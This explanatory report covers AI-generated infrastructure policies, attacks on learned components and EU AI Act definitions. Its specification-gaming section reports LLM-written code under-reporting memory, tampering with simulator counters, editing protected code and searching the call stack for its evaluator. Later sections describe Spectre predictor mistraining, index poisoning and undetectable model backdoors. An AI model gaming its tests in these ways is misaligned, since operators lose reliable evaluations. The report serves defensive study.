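### What happened when a model wrote the whole policy

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), a paper by the same Texas group for an April 2027 conference, documents several such faults. Before presenting their own system, the group had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write complete cache policies for the libCacheSim simulator and scored the policies on ten recordings of disk requests.

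In the first experiment, the model worked in a simple loop for 50 rounds. Each policy must report to the simulator how many bytes of metadata it keeps about each stored object. The simulator adds that figure to the object's size when it checks whether another object will fit. Several candidate policies, including the best, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40.

If each object is 100 bytes but is counted as 116, a cache of 1.16 million bytes appears to have room for 10,000 objects. They actually take up 140 bytes each, or 1.4 million bytes, so the policy gets more hits because it has a fifth more memory than its rivals. The team found the problem by reading the code and corrected the figures by hand. The best corrected policy still reduced misses by 1.2 to 13.7 per cent compared with evicting the oldest arrival first, which is about as good as several human designs.

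The second experiment used Claude Code, a coding agent that can search files, run commands and test its own work. It produced ten policies independently, for about $3 each. None under-reported its metadata, but four altered counters in the simulator that policies may read but not change.

The second-best of the ten policies also contained a double-free bug, which could release the same memory twice and so crash a program or corrupt its data. libCacheSim removes an object either when the policy chooses to evict it or when the caller asks to delete it. The bug was in the code for deletion, but the evaluator tested only eviction, so the policy passed every test.

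(The paper's main text and appendix differ on some details. The appendix says that all 50 of the first experiment's candidates under-reported their metadata, and it gives larger gains for the agent's policies.)

The team also tried giving the model much less freedom. A standard policy picked eight objects, and the model's code only chose which of the eight to evict. None of the serious faults appeared, but there was little improvement. The best policy built on "least recently used" reduced misses by at most 7.8 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the unmodified rule.

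### Vulcan and its restricted language

Vulcan divides a policy into parts and lets the language model write only the code that makes the decision, which takes one of two forms. A Rank function scores items, such as cached objects or waiting tasks, so that the system can sort them. A Value function returns a single number, such as a processor speed or the amount of data a sender may have in transit.

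Developers write everything else, including the code that collects measurements and carries out the decision. In the team's case studies, this took 62 to 104 lines. A shared library keeps running averages, percentiles and similar statistics, which the model's code can read without storing anything. A cache policy in Vulcan therefore never reports its own metadata and has no access to the simulator's counters.

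The model has to write its function in Anvil, a small language based on C++. Anvil has numbers, arithmetic, conditions and loops with a fixed limit. It leaves out the features that make the serious faults possible:

| Left out of Anvil | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | Reading or writing the wrong part of memory |
| Requests for new memory, and data kept between calls | Double frees, and memory use that grows until the machine runs out |
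| Functions that call themselves, and loops without a limit | Code that never finishes |

A compiler rejects any program that uses a forbidden feature and translates the others into C. The resulting guarantees hold for every program it accepts, so nobody has to review each one for memory errors.

The restrictions did little to reduce performance. On the spot-instance problem, with savings measured against a simple greedy scheduler, Vulcan's rule saved 4.9 times as much as the published human rule and 1.7 times as much as a rule from an unrestricted Berkeley-style search with the same budget. In a harder version with several regions, it saved about 7 per cent less than the rule from the unrestricted search. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that a smaller space of possible programs helps the search find good ones sooner.

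### What Anvil can't guarantee

The guarantees depend on code outside the language. Anvil programs call the statistics library, which is written in ordinary C++, and a memory error there would affect every policy that uses it. Someone has to check the library and the Anvil compiler thoroughly, but only once, and each has about 3,500 lines.

Anvil also ensures that a program finishes, but not that it finishes quickly. Vulcan's cache policies took on average 13 times as long to run as "least recently used". That may be fine for a cache that holds a few large files but much too slow for one that handles millions of requests a second.

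The three guarantees that the team lists also don't cover division by zero. One of the paper's cache rules, printed in simplified form, divides an object's request count by the time between its arrival and its latest request. That time can be zero for an object that has just arrived. The full version of the rule may well handle this case.

A safe program can still make terrible decisions, just as a scheduler that passes Linux's BPF checks can. A Value function that always chose to wait would be valid Anvil but would make every job miss its deadline. Only the evaluator can reject such rules, and it tests only what somebody thought to include. Even sensible rules may be mediocre. Of 32 cache policies that Vulcan produced for different workloads and cache sizes, two beat all nine established policies and 13 ranked in the top three.

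### Specification gaming

The cache policies that reported 16 bytes are an example of *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The stated objective was a high hit rate, and the purpose was a high hit rate within a fixed amount of memory. The term doesn't imply that the language model meant to cheat. Specification gaming can result from a random error, because the search keeps an error that raises the score and builds on it. The double-free bug isn't an example, because it didn't raise the score and the tests just missed it.

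The Berkeley team also observed specification gaming. In a search for code that detects failures in groups of AI agents, some candidate programs skipped a stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the whole task.

#### The programs that kept every token

A clearer case comes from a search for ways to save memory in language models. When a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the KV cache. For a long prompt, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. Before the model starts its answer, a system can save memory by discarding the numbers stored for the tokens that seem least important.

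In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that choose which tokens to keep in the cache. The evaluator then tested how well the language model could still answer questions about the prompt. The model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. In two of the searches, the winning rule scored 95.6, supposedly after discarding 88 per cent of the tokens.

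The researchers thought this was suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the rules had kept and found that the rules had kept all of them. A correct program sorts the tokens so that the best k come last, then returns only those k (491 for a prompt of 4,096 tokens). The language model had deleted the five characters that cut the list down to the last k, so the program returned the whole list in a new order. The evaluator did not count the returned tokens. After the team restored the missing characters, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0.

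The same thing happened in a longer search, and it was more troubling because this time comments in the file marked the function that cuts the list as off limits. After 1,073 rounds, the search had a legitimate and very good rule, which scored 90.7 in a test that discarded 83 per cent of tokens. By round 1,264, a new program that scored 95.6 had replaced it. In that program, the language model had rewritten the off-limits function and removed the same five characters. OpenEvolve didn't enforce the markers, and its standard prompt didn't mention them.

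The rule that Poudel and colleagues finally recommend is genuine and scores 84.6 at 88 per cent, but people did most of the work on it. They redesigned the search after each failure, and the last round of automated search improved their starting point by only about 0.2 points.

#### The program that looked for its examiner

A case from October 2026 is harder to explain as an accident than the deletion of five characters. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) ran many searches on the CloudCast problem. Each candidate receives the prices and speeds of the links between clouds and must find a cheap route for the data. The score is 1 ÷ (1 + cost in dollars), so a cost of $99 gives 0.01.

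Some candidates written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 0.015, which would mean a cost below about $66. Real solutions seemed to reach only around 0.01. When the researchers read the code, they found a program that searched the call stack, the computer's record of which function called which, for functions with "sim", "eval" or "runner" in their names. It then tried to use those functions to score various routes and return the best.

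A program that calls its evaluator would be useless in practice, because the evaluator wouldn't be there. The trick also took several lines of purposeful code. This shows that a language model can write code about its own test as well as about the problem, though it doesn't reveal what, if anything, the model was aiming at.

#### An earlier warning

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used a similar search to write code for graphics processors. The company claimed that some of this code ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Outside users soon found that one supposedly very fast piece was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana then revised its claims and acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the check for correct answers.

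### Rules that nothing enforced

In all these searches, people took a rule for granted that no program enforced. Shen and colleagues formally define the general problem as minimising an objective function among solutions that meet every requirement. A search can't directly observe the function's true value or whether a solution meets every requirement. It gets feedback from a particular set of tests, often in a simulator, so a candidate can do well on those tests while breaking a requirement or doing worse on the objective in real use.

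| Search | Rule that nothing enforced | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cache policies, simple loop | Report all the metadata you use | Corrected by hand, then made impossible in Vulcan |
| Cache policies, coding agent | Don't change the simulator's counters | Made impossible in Vulcan |
| KV cache | Return only k tokens | Evaluator now counts them |
| KV cache, longer search | Don't edit the protected code | Proposed change to reject such edits |
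| CloudCast | Use only the information provided | Scores above 0.015 thrown out |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Compute the answer yourself | Stricter evaluation code |

The CloudCast response is the weakest because it removes any candidate that scores above a cut-off. This would discard a real breakthrough and keep a program that cheated but gained only a little. The cut-off was good enough for a study that compared search methods, but an operator couldn't rely on it to choose a policy for use.

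Counting the tokens is better because it tests the rule directly. Poudel's team now checks that each program returns exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no repeats and none from outside the prompt. A program that fails is invalid and gets no score, however well the language model answers. The check is looser for policies that keep tokens in blocks of 20, because the number kept depends on the code that selects the blocks. A program that kept every token could meet the remaining conditions, so the looser check works only if the search can't rewrite the block-selection code.

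General measures can also make evaluators harder to fool. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring several qualities at once, adding tests designed to expose cheating, and using workloads varied enough to catch rules that fit only one pattern. They also suggest testing in stages, from a quick estimate through more detailed simulators to the real system. TAILOR improves the search's objective by focusing on the worst cases, but that wouldn't have stopped a candidate from misreporting its memory.

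Vulcan's approach is the most thorough because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the trick. It would probably have prevented the other failures in policy code. A Rank function only scores tokens, and the developer's code would then keep the top k. An Anvil program cannot inspect the call stack. In their longer search, Poudel and colleagues divided the work in much the same way, so that the model handled the scoring and fixed code chose which tokens to keep, but they marked the boundary with comments, whereas Vulcan enforces it with a compiler.

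Some useful policies can't be expressed with Rank and Value. Vulcan's designers acknowledge this, and also that splitting a complicated decision into several parts gets awkward. In the multi-region version of the spot-instance problem, one function decides whether to move a job and another decides where, so the first can't take into account that an especially good destination is available.

### Caught in research

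Researchers or outside users found all of these faults in experiments, and none of the policies was running a live service. There is no public report of a similar fault in a live policy, including the two known production examples, Google's rules for Borg and for merging files in its Spanner database. But outsiders can't rerun Google's simulator or see the rejected candidates, so the evidence that these two rules have no such faults comes mostly from Google.

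Few operators have reported using policies written by language models. In their survey of November 2026, Shen and colleagues compare results from simulators, real clusters and production separately, because the size of the reported gains depends on where the test took place. They regard the field's results as a research agenda, not as evidence that language models can replace infrastructure specialists. The Berkeley and Texas results fit that description, since nearly all come from simulators. However, Vulcan's rule for moving data between fast and slow memory also worked on real hardware, where it was 14 per cent faster than a good human design on one program and about equal on the others.

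It is somewhat concerning that unusual scores exposed only some of the faults. The KV-cache programs stood out because they scored almost as well as no compression, and the CloudCast programs because they beat an apparent ceiling. But the cache policies that under-reported their metadata showed gains that looked normal for a decent new policy, and the team found the fault only by reading the code.

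The faults would have appeared at different times in service. A KV-cache rule that kept every token would have run out of memory on the first long prompts, and engineers would have noticed within hours. A cache that used a fifth more memory than it reported might have run for weeks before a busy day pushed the server over its limit. The policy with the double-free bug would have worked normally until somebody deleted an object by name.

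## Deliberate manipulation of learned components

The failures described so far were accidental, but users can also deliberately cause a component to fail if it learns from their behaviour, because that behaviour is its training data. The best-studied example is the branch predictor, which is in almost every modern processor.

### How a branch predictor learns

A branch is a point where a program's next step depends on a test, such as whether a number is below 100. The processor may still be fetching that number from memory, which can take several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, it guesses the result of the test and continues along that path. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work and goes back to the branch.

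Traditional predictors keep small counters that go up when a branch is taken and down when it isn't. In 2001, Jiménez and Lin, in *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons*, replaced the counters with perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. A perceptron has one weight for each of the last few branches, plus a weight w₀ for the branch's general tendency. Each recent branch counts as x = +1 if the program took it and −1 if not. The predictor computes

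y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and predicts "taken" if y is zero or more. When the processor knows the real outcome, t (again +1 or −1), it adds t to w₀ and t × xᵢ to every other weight. It makes this update if the prediction was wrong or if y was too close to zero to be a confident prediction.

Suppose the last three branches were taken, not taken and taken, and the weights are 1, −4, 2 and 1. Then y = 1 − 4 − 2 + 1 = −4, so the predictor predicts that the branch will not be taken. If the program takes it, the weights become 2, −3, 1 and 2. With the same history, y is now 2 − 3 − 1 + 2 = 0, and the prediction changes to "taken". Anyone who can make a branch go the same way a few times can therefore train the predictor to predict that direction.

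In simulations with 4 kilobytes of storage, the perceptron predictor mispredicted 6.89 per cent of branches, about a tenth fewer than gshare, a leading design based on counters. Jiménez and Lin also liked that engineers can read the weights to see why the predictor made a prediction. Reading the weights wouldn't expose an attacker, though, because after hostile training they look like those of any branch that usually goes one way.

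Chipmakers publish little about their predictors. AMD has said that its Ryzen processors contain "an artificial intelligence neural network" that learns a program's likely path from past runs, but that description doesn't specify a perceptron. Slides on the history of the field by Seznec (2019) include a remark that one Intel designer "laughs heartily when I ask him how it works".

### How a wrong guess leaks a secret

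*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, January 2018) showed that a processor's wrong guesses can do more than waste time, even though the processor discards their results. Engineers had assumed otherwise for years.

Suppose a program holds a list of 100 public values, with a secret stored elsewhere in its memory. Before reading from the list, the program checks that the requested position is within range. An attacker makes many valid requests, which train the predictor to treat the check as likely to succeed. The attacker then requests a position far outside the list, where the secret is stored. The processor acts on the prediction before the check finishes, so it reads the secret and uses it to choose which other piece of memory to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the result.

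The program never returns the secret, but the piece of memory it loaded is still in the processor's cache. Cached data loads faster, so the attacker can time memory loads to find out which piece it was, and that reveals the secret. Kocher and colleagues showed that Intel, AMD and ARM-based chips were vulnerable. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the memory of the browser running it.

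Spectre attacks can exploit predictors simpler than a perceptron. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) classifies the attacks by the part of the processor that makes the wrong prediction. One such part, the branch target buffer, is little more than a table of where earlier branches went. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (August 2026) reported that researchers had made all the major variants work on processors from SiFive and T-Head, although many people had assumed that simpler chip designs were immune.

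### A specification without secrecy

The predictors in these attacks met their specification. A processor's instruction set, the published definition of what each instruction does, leaves out predictors and caches. *Triosecuris* (2026) explains that they therefore shouldn't affect the results of computations. Every program still produces the right answer during a Spectre attack, but the instruction set doesn't specify what the timing may reveal.

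Neither a test of the processor's outputs against the right answers nor a formal proof that the outputs were always right would have found a fault. This is the same problem of an omitted property as in Aurora's case, on a much larger scale. Kocher and colleagues concluded that a long-term solution requires instruction sets to specify which information a processor may expose. An auditor of a learned component that serves several customers should likewise ask what one customer can find out about another from the component's decisions or their timing, even if every decision is legal.

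### Repairs that keep failing

Most defences for the branch target buffer either separate one program's predictions from another's or erase predictions before they can do harm. In 2025 and 2026, researchers bypassed both kinds of defence.

Separation relies on the processor tracking which software each prediction belongs to. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi) found that predictors receive some of this information late, which can break the separation on Intel chips. The researchers who found another flaw, VMScape, say the predictors in all of AMD's Zen processors can't distinguish a virtual machine from the computer hosting it (quoted in Openwall, 2025). Even perfect separation is not enough, because an attacker can get the operating system kernel to mistrain the predictor on its own code. *Training Solo*, by the university research group VUSec, describes attacks that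 do this and read kernel memory on recent Intel chips at up to 17 kilobytes a second.

Erasing has a different weakness, because there is always a gap between the wipe and the next prediction. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* describes an attack from August 2026 that uses this gap, which on AMD chips is only two instructions long. The attackers time an interrupt, a brief pause for a routine task, so that it alters the predictor just after the wipe. On an AMD machine running a current version of Linux, they read about five bytes of protected memory a second and copied the system's password file in half of their attempts.

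A month later, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) showed that when a system replaces a piece of code with new code in the same place, a prediction left over from the old code can send the processor to the wrong point in the new code. One of the group's exploits used an older form of Linux's BPF and leaked eight bytes a second.

Some repairs slow systems more than others. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), a security notice, reports that its update changed results on standard benchmarks by no more than the normal variation between runs. The VMScape fix clears the predictor when control passes from a virtual machine to the host's supporting software, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* says that workloads that switch between the two often will slow down the most. For the interrupt attack, a second wipe seems workable on AMD chips but could make the attack more reliable on Intel's. Blocking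 interrupts during the gap would probably slow the system too much. The public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses now has a category for shared predictor state, and GCVE's *CWE-1423* lists six vulnerabilities in it, the latest from May 2026.

### Poisoned data in a learned index

Data poisoning means adding records to a model's training data to make the model worse. Learned indexes, which predict where a record sits in a sorted table, are unusually vulnerable to it because one new record changes the position of every record after it.

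Suppose a table holds the keys 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in positions 1 to 5. A straight line predicts every position exactly. If somebody adds 21, 22 and 23, the last three original keys move to positions 6, 7 and 8. The best straight line then misses some keys by more than one position.

*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) describes a program that chooses such keys. The program has access to the legitimate data and may add up to 20 per cent more before training. On artificial data, it increased the index's mean squared error by a factor of up to 300. (The abstract gives 3,000, but the detailed results report that figure only for single small models within the index.) On two real datasets, of salaries in a Florida county and the latitudes of schools, the error rose by a factor of 4 to 24.

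The harm is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. A 24-fold rise in squared error is only about a fivefold rise in the typical distance between the predicted and true positions. In the salary data, adding 10 per cent more keys tripled the average distance. A binary search needs fewer than two extra steps to cover a range three times as wide. Kornaropoulos and colleagues couldn't measure the lost time directly, because the fast code for the original index wasn't public.

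The researchers see two possible defences, both with drawbacks. A more robust model could replace the straight lines, but learned indexes are small and fast largely because each line needs only two to four stored numbers. The poisoned keys could instead be found and removed, but they tend to sit among legitimate keys in crowded parts of the table, so the researchers think that an existing detection method, TRIM, would also remove many real records. Replacing any model whose error is too large with a B-tree, as the original design allows, would at least limit the damage.

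### Attacks on an index in use

An index that accepts new records has to reorganise itself, which gives an attacker more to exploit. In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024) target ALEX, an index that leaves gaps for new records and retrains its models as the data changes. In a complexity attack, a few chosen inputs cause a disproportionate amount of work.

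The most serious attack exhausted all of the machine's memory with a few hundred insertions. When part of the ALEX index becomes too slow, ALEX splits that part and may double a table to make room. The attack uses inputs for which splitting never helps, so the table keeps doubling. A subtler attack increased memory use by up to 31 per cent.

A third attack made ALEX retrain constantly. The paper's abstract reports a slowdown of up to 1,641 times, but that was on a version modified to resist the memory attacks. On the original ALEX, the slowdown was about 2 to 12 times in the tests that finished, while some others ran out of memory. The modification therefore seems to have made this attack far worse, so an auditor should repeat all the attacks after each repair.

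Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, repeated both kinds of attack on ALEX. Poisoning the data before building the index slowed lookups by at most 3 per cent, which was within measurement noise. Inserting hostile keys during use slowed them by up to 2.8 times. Jue timed only the lookups, while Yang and colleagues also counted the insertions, which may partly explain why their slowdowns were larger.

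In Jue's tests, attackers who inserted keys at random often did as much damage as those who could see inside the index. This makes the attack easier, but it also suggests that some of the slowdown isn't specific to attacks. Jue acknowledges that ordinary growth in skewed data could have similar effects. Jue didn't test the insertion attack on the standard B-tree, so the results don't show how much an ordinary index would have slowed down.

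Hand-written data structures can have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues cite attacks from 2003 in which chosen inputs made a hash table, a common structure for looking up data quickly, behave almost like a plain list. A B-tree has a proven limit on its lookup time whatever the data, so an operator who expects hostile users can choose one and give up the learned index's extra speed. The danger is still mostly in the future because, as Yang and colleagues note, the large shared databases where strangers' records mix don't generally use learned indexes yet.

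### Query planners and congestion controllers

*Learned-Database Systems Security* (2022) points out that a query planner that learns from past queries creates a new way for information to pass from the users who ran them to the users who run later ones. One user could slow down another's queries by poisoning the planner, or could learn something about another's past queries. The paper demonstrates a timing attack on Bao, the planner that steers PostgreSQL. As with Spectre, the database can answer every query correctly and still leak information through its timing.

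Cardinality estimators, which predict how many rows a step will produce, can be poisoned for the same reason if they train on completed queries. An operator could train a separate model for each customer, though each model would have less data. Testing a new plan before using it, as QO-Advisor does, would also catch many poisoned choices, but the trial runs would take extra computing time.

Other people's traffic affects the network measurements that congestion controllers use as inputs. An attacker who controls a link can cut it, so the important question is how much harm a small disturbance can do. Small random errors in the measured delay were enough to disrupt Orca, and an attacker could choose more harmful ones.

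*CCLab* (2026) trains an attacking program to disturb, within set limits, either the controller's measurements or the network itself. The team ran it against both learned and hand-written controllers. Unlike REGUARD, which looks for bad conditions that might occur naturally, the program can falsify what the controller measures. The team then used the hostile conditions as training data, and the resulting controllers did better than existing learned ones in both difficult and normal conditions. This is encouraging because fine-tuning made Sage worse on ordinary traffic. But a controller trained against one attacker may still fail against another, and even Canopy's training with a verifier left many steps without a full proof.

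### Backdoors that no test can find

Users can steer a component only if it learns from them. A vendor that trains a model before selling it has more control and could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice.

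Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In outline, the vendor adds a signature check to an ordinary model:

1. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever output the vendor wants.
2. Otherwise, it gives the ordinary model's output.

A tester without the key can't produce a valid signature, so every test gives the ordinary result. The method works for any model. It relies on forging signatures being computationally infeasible, as most online security does, and on the tester seeing only inputs and outputs. Someone who could read the model's internals might notice the signature check.

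The second construction removes that last assumption, but only for certain training methods that use randomly chosen features. The backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the network's weights and all its training data. The vendor can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. This proof also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions. Neither result is evidence that any vendor has done this.

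### Auditing a model from a vendor

These results mean that an auditor can't certify a supplied model as free of backdoors just because it passed many tests. Even in a small model, testing is very unlikely to find a well-hidden trigger. If each of the 11 inputs to LLVM's inlining network could take 100 values, there would be 10²² combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 300,000 years.

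Exact solvers can examine small networks, which gives these networks some protection against manipulation. A signature check would be hard to hide in Aurora because it would probably need many more units than Aurora's 48. A short rule in readable code, like the one in Borg, has even less room for a signature check, while a language model has plenty of room.

For larger models, the auditor can ask what a backdoor could achieve. A backdoor in LLVM's inlining network could do little more than make some programs larger or slower, but one in a filter that separates people from bots could let an attacker in at any time. Limits that hold whatever the model does, such as a learned index's search range or Tsai's reserved places, protect equally well against a dishonest vendor and a bad model.

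The buyer can also repeat the training with random numbers that the vendor didn't choose, which would block the method in the second construction. Retraining LLVM's first inlining network would take about half a day. Retraining doesn't help if the vendor has poisoned the data, so the buyer would ideally use its own code as the training data. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this by Goldwasser and three others.

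YouTube's HALP learns only while in service, so it avoids the problem of hidden training by a vendor. But its training data comes from viewers' requests, and someone who could send enough of them might be able to influence which videos stay in the cache. Users can't retrain LLVM's network by compiling programs, but they have to trust whoever trained it.

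## Which components are recorded and regulated as AI

An auditor has to know that a model exists before asking who trained it. People who use Chrome on Android can't tell that a neural network helped compile the browser, and YouTube's viewers can't tell that another one manages the cache. Most of what outsiders know about learned components in use comes from papers and posts that the operators chose to publish. Laws and record-keeping standards could make disclosure routine, but many of them apply only to what they define as AI.

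### The EU's definition

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers only "AI systems" and the general-purpose models behind many of them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy towards explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt once it is in use but does not have to.

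The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each element. Infrastructure software meets most of them easily, because "machine" includes processors and memory, and "virtual environments" include data flows and other software. Four components from different parts of the field compare as follows:

| Element | HALP, YouTube's cache policy | Bao, a query planner | Perceptron branch predictor | Borg scheduling rule |
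|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objective | Keep what viewers will request soonest | Shorter running times | Fewer wrong guesses | Less stranded capacity |
| Infers how to produce its output | Yes, from past requests | Yes, from past running times | Yes, from past branches | The search did, but the finished rule doesn't |
| Output | A prediction, then an eviction | A choice of plan | A prediction | A score for each machine |
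| Adapts in use (optional) | Yes | Yes, if the operator retrains it | Yes | No |

On a plain reading, the first three are AI systems. The branch predictor may fit best, since it never stops adapting, and AMD has described one as artificial intelligence. LLVM's inlining network doesn't change after release, but that doesn't exclude it, because the definition doesn't require adaptation.

The Commission gives ordinary databases as an example of software outside the definition, because they involve no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of their life. Its sample query is to find all the customers who bought a certain product in the last month. A database that used Bao to plan this query would return the same list, but it would involve learning, so the Commission's reason for the exclusion would no longer apply.

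### Code that a search produced

The Borg rule is harder to classify. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". No person defined this rule, because Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found it. The Commission also reads "infers how to" as referring to the building phase, and allows an element to be present during that phase but absent when the system runs. On that reading, a rule found by automated search could be an AI system even though the finished code learns nothing.

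The opposite reading is at least as natural. The Act's definition depends on whether the system itself infers, and here AlphaEvolve inferred the rule, while Borg only calculates a formula. In use, the rule matches the Commission's description of a classical heuristic, which applies predefined rules. If software counted as an AI system because an AI wrote it, much of the software written this year would qualify. A court would probably avoid that result, though none seems to have considered the question. Neither the Act nor the guidelines contain a narrower test, such as whether a search selected the code by its score.

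### The exclusion for optimisation

The guidelines also exclude some systems that infer, but only "in a narrow manner". One group is systems that improve mathematical optimisation, including machine-learning models that speed up a calculation by supplying "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". That phrase would fairly describe most of the learned components in operating systems and databases.

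The Commission places outside the definition a satellite network system that uses a model to predict traffic and help allocate power and bandwidth. Traditional methods may be too slow to allocate these as demand shifts between regions. A learned scheduler that allocates processors and memory in a data centre does much the same job.

The Commission's reason is that these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". It suggests that one sign of this is many years of established use. Any adjustments the system makes to itself should improve its computational performance, not change its decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

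This reasoning works well enough for branch predictors, which have used perceptrons in published designs since 2001. It applies much less clearly to HALP, which has been in production only since 2022. HALP keeps changing its decision-making model, but to improve computational performance, so it has features from both sides of the Commission's distinction. The satellite model also performs about as well as established methods, whereas operators adopt learned components because they perform better. Read literally, the example is a closer match for a component that brings no improvement in results than for one that does, which the Commission presumably didn't intend.

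The case for excluding at least part of Microsoft's QO-Advisor is stronger, because its final check uses linear regression, which the Commission lists among traditional methods. Another exclusion covers any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule".

### The Irish objection

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human-rights group, criticised the guidelines as soon as the Commission released them in February 2025. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the group points out that, under recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. The group argues that any one of these is enough, so the Commission can't accept that a model infers and then call it basic data processing.

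The group calls the argument from long use "bizarre" because a system's age has nothing to do with whether it is AI. It objects similarly to excluding simple prediction systems because of their performance. Its main concern is decisions about people. It argues that the law should still cover a regression model that helps decide who receives public assistance, even if it doesn't cover the same mathematics when used only to speed up a calculation.

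The first two objections are convincing, and the Commission kept the disputed wording in the July 2025 text. The third supports leaving out many infrastructure components, because it rests on the premise that context matters more than method.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission writes that such systems "may" fall outside the definition and that each needs its own assessment. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it also committed to updating the guidelines as new cases arise.

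### What the label would change

Even if HALP is an AI system, the Act requires very little of its operator. The European Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. One light duty does apply to all of them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires companies to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, but not to guarantee any particular level. Google presumably does this already for its cache engineers. An operator doesn't have to tell its users that an ordinary learned cache exists.

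The demanding rules, such as those on technical documentation and data quality, apply to "high-risk" systems. Infrastructure software could fall into that category if it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

### What counts as a safety component

The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system must meet three conditions to qualify through this route:

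- Its provider intends it to be a safety component.
- It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same scheduler could therefore be high-risk at one cloud company and not at another. A designated company doesn't have to tell its supplier about the designation, though it can demand compliance in its purchasing documents.

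The draft interprets "safety component" narrowly, as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not systems that optimise a network or predict its load. Learned schedulers, caches and congestion controllers would almost never be high-risk either. Components used only for cybersecurity are also excluded, which would probably rule out Cloudflare's bot filter, although a faulty file for it took down much of the company's network.

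The July 2026 amendment rewrote the legal definition so that a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like "performance optimisation" and "service efficiency", but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

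A learned scheduler might run the computers that dispatch ambulances. Its purpose is efficiency, so the exclusion seems to apply, but somebody could die if it starves the dispatch program of computing time. The amended text doesn't make clear whether the exclusion applies in this case. It omits the draft's requirement that the protection be direct, so it may cover more than the Commission's examples, which were first published before the amendment became law.

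Those examples are also hard to reconcile with each other. The Commission treats a system that controls traffic lights and exchanges data with drivers as high-risk, partly because gridlock could obstruct ambulances. Yet it treats a forecasting system for the electricity grid as not high-risk because the link to harm isn't direct, even though it accepts that bad forecasts could destabilise the grid and disrupt supply. A cache policy that overloads a database behind an emergency service has an equally indirect link to harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are due another round of comments before adoption, and even the final version won't be binding.

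A learned scheduler inside a robot would instead fall under product-safety law. The July amendment moves most of the rules for AI in machinery from the AI Act to the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission has to add matching safety requirements to that regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The dates now in force

The European Union has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, on quality management.

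According to McCann FitzGerald, critical-infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption is odd for models that learn continuously, because training could replace all the weights of a model like HALP many times without changing its design, and the exemption would still apply.

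### Laws that apply to any software

Other laws apply whether or not a product contains AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". The definition covers hardware and software, including components sold separately, according to the copy of the law on Springlex. A processor with a learned branch predictor and a database with a learned planner are such products.

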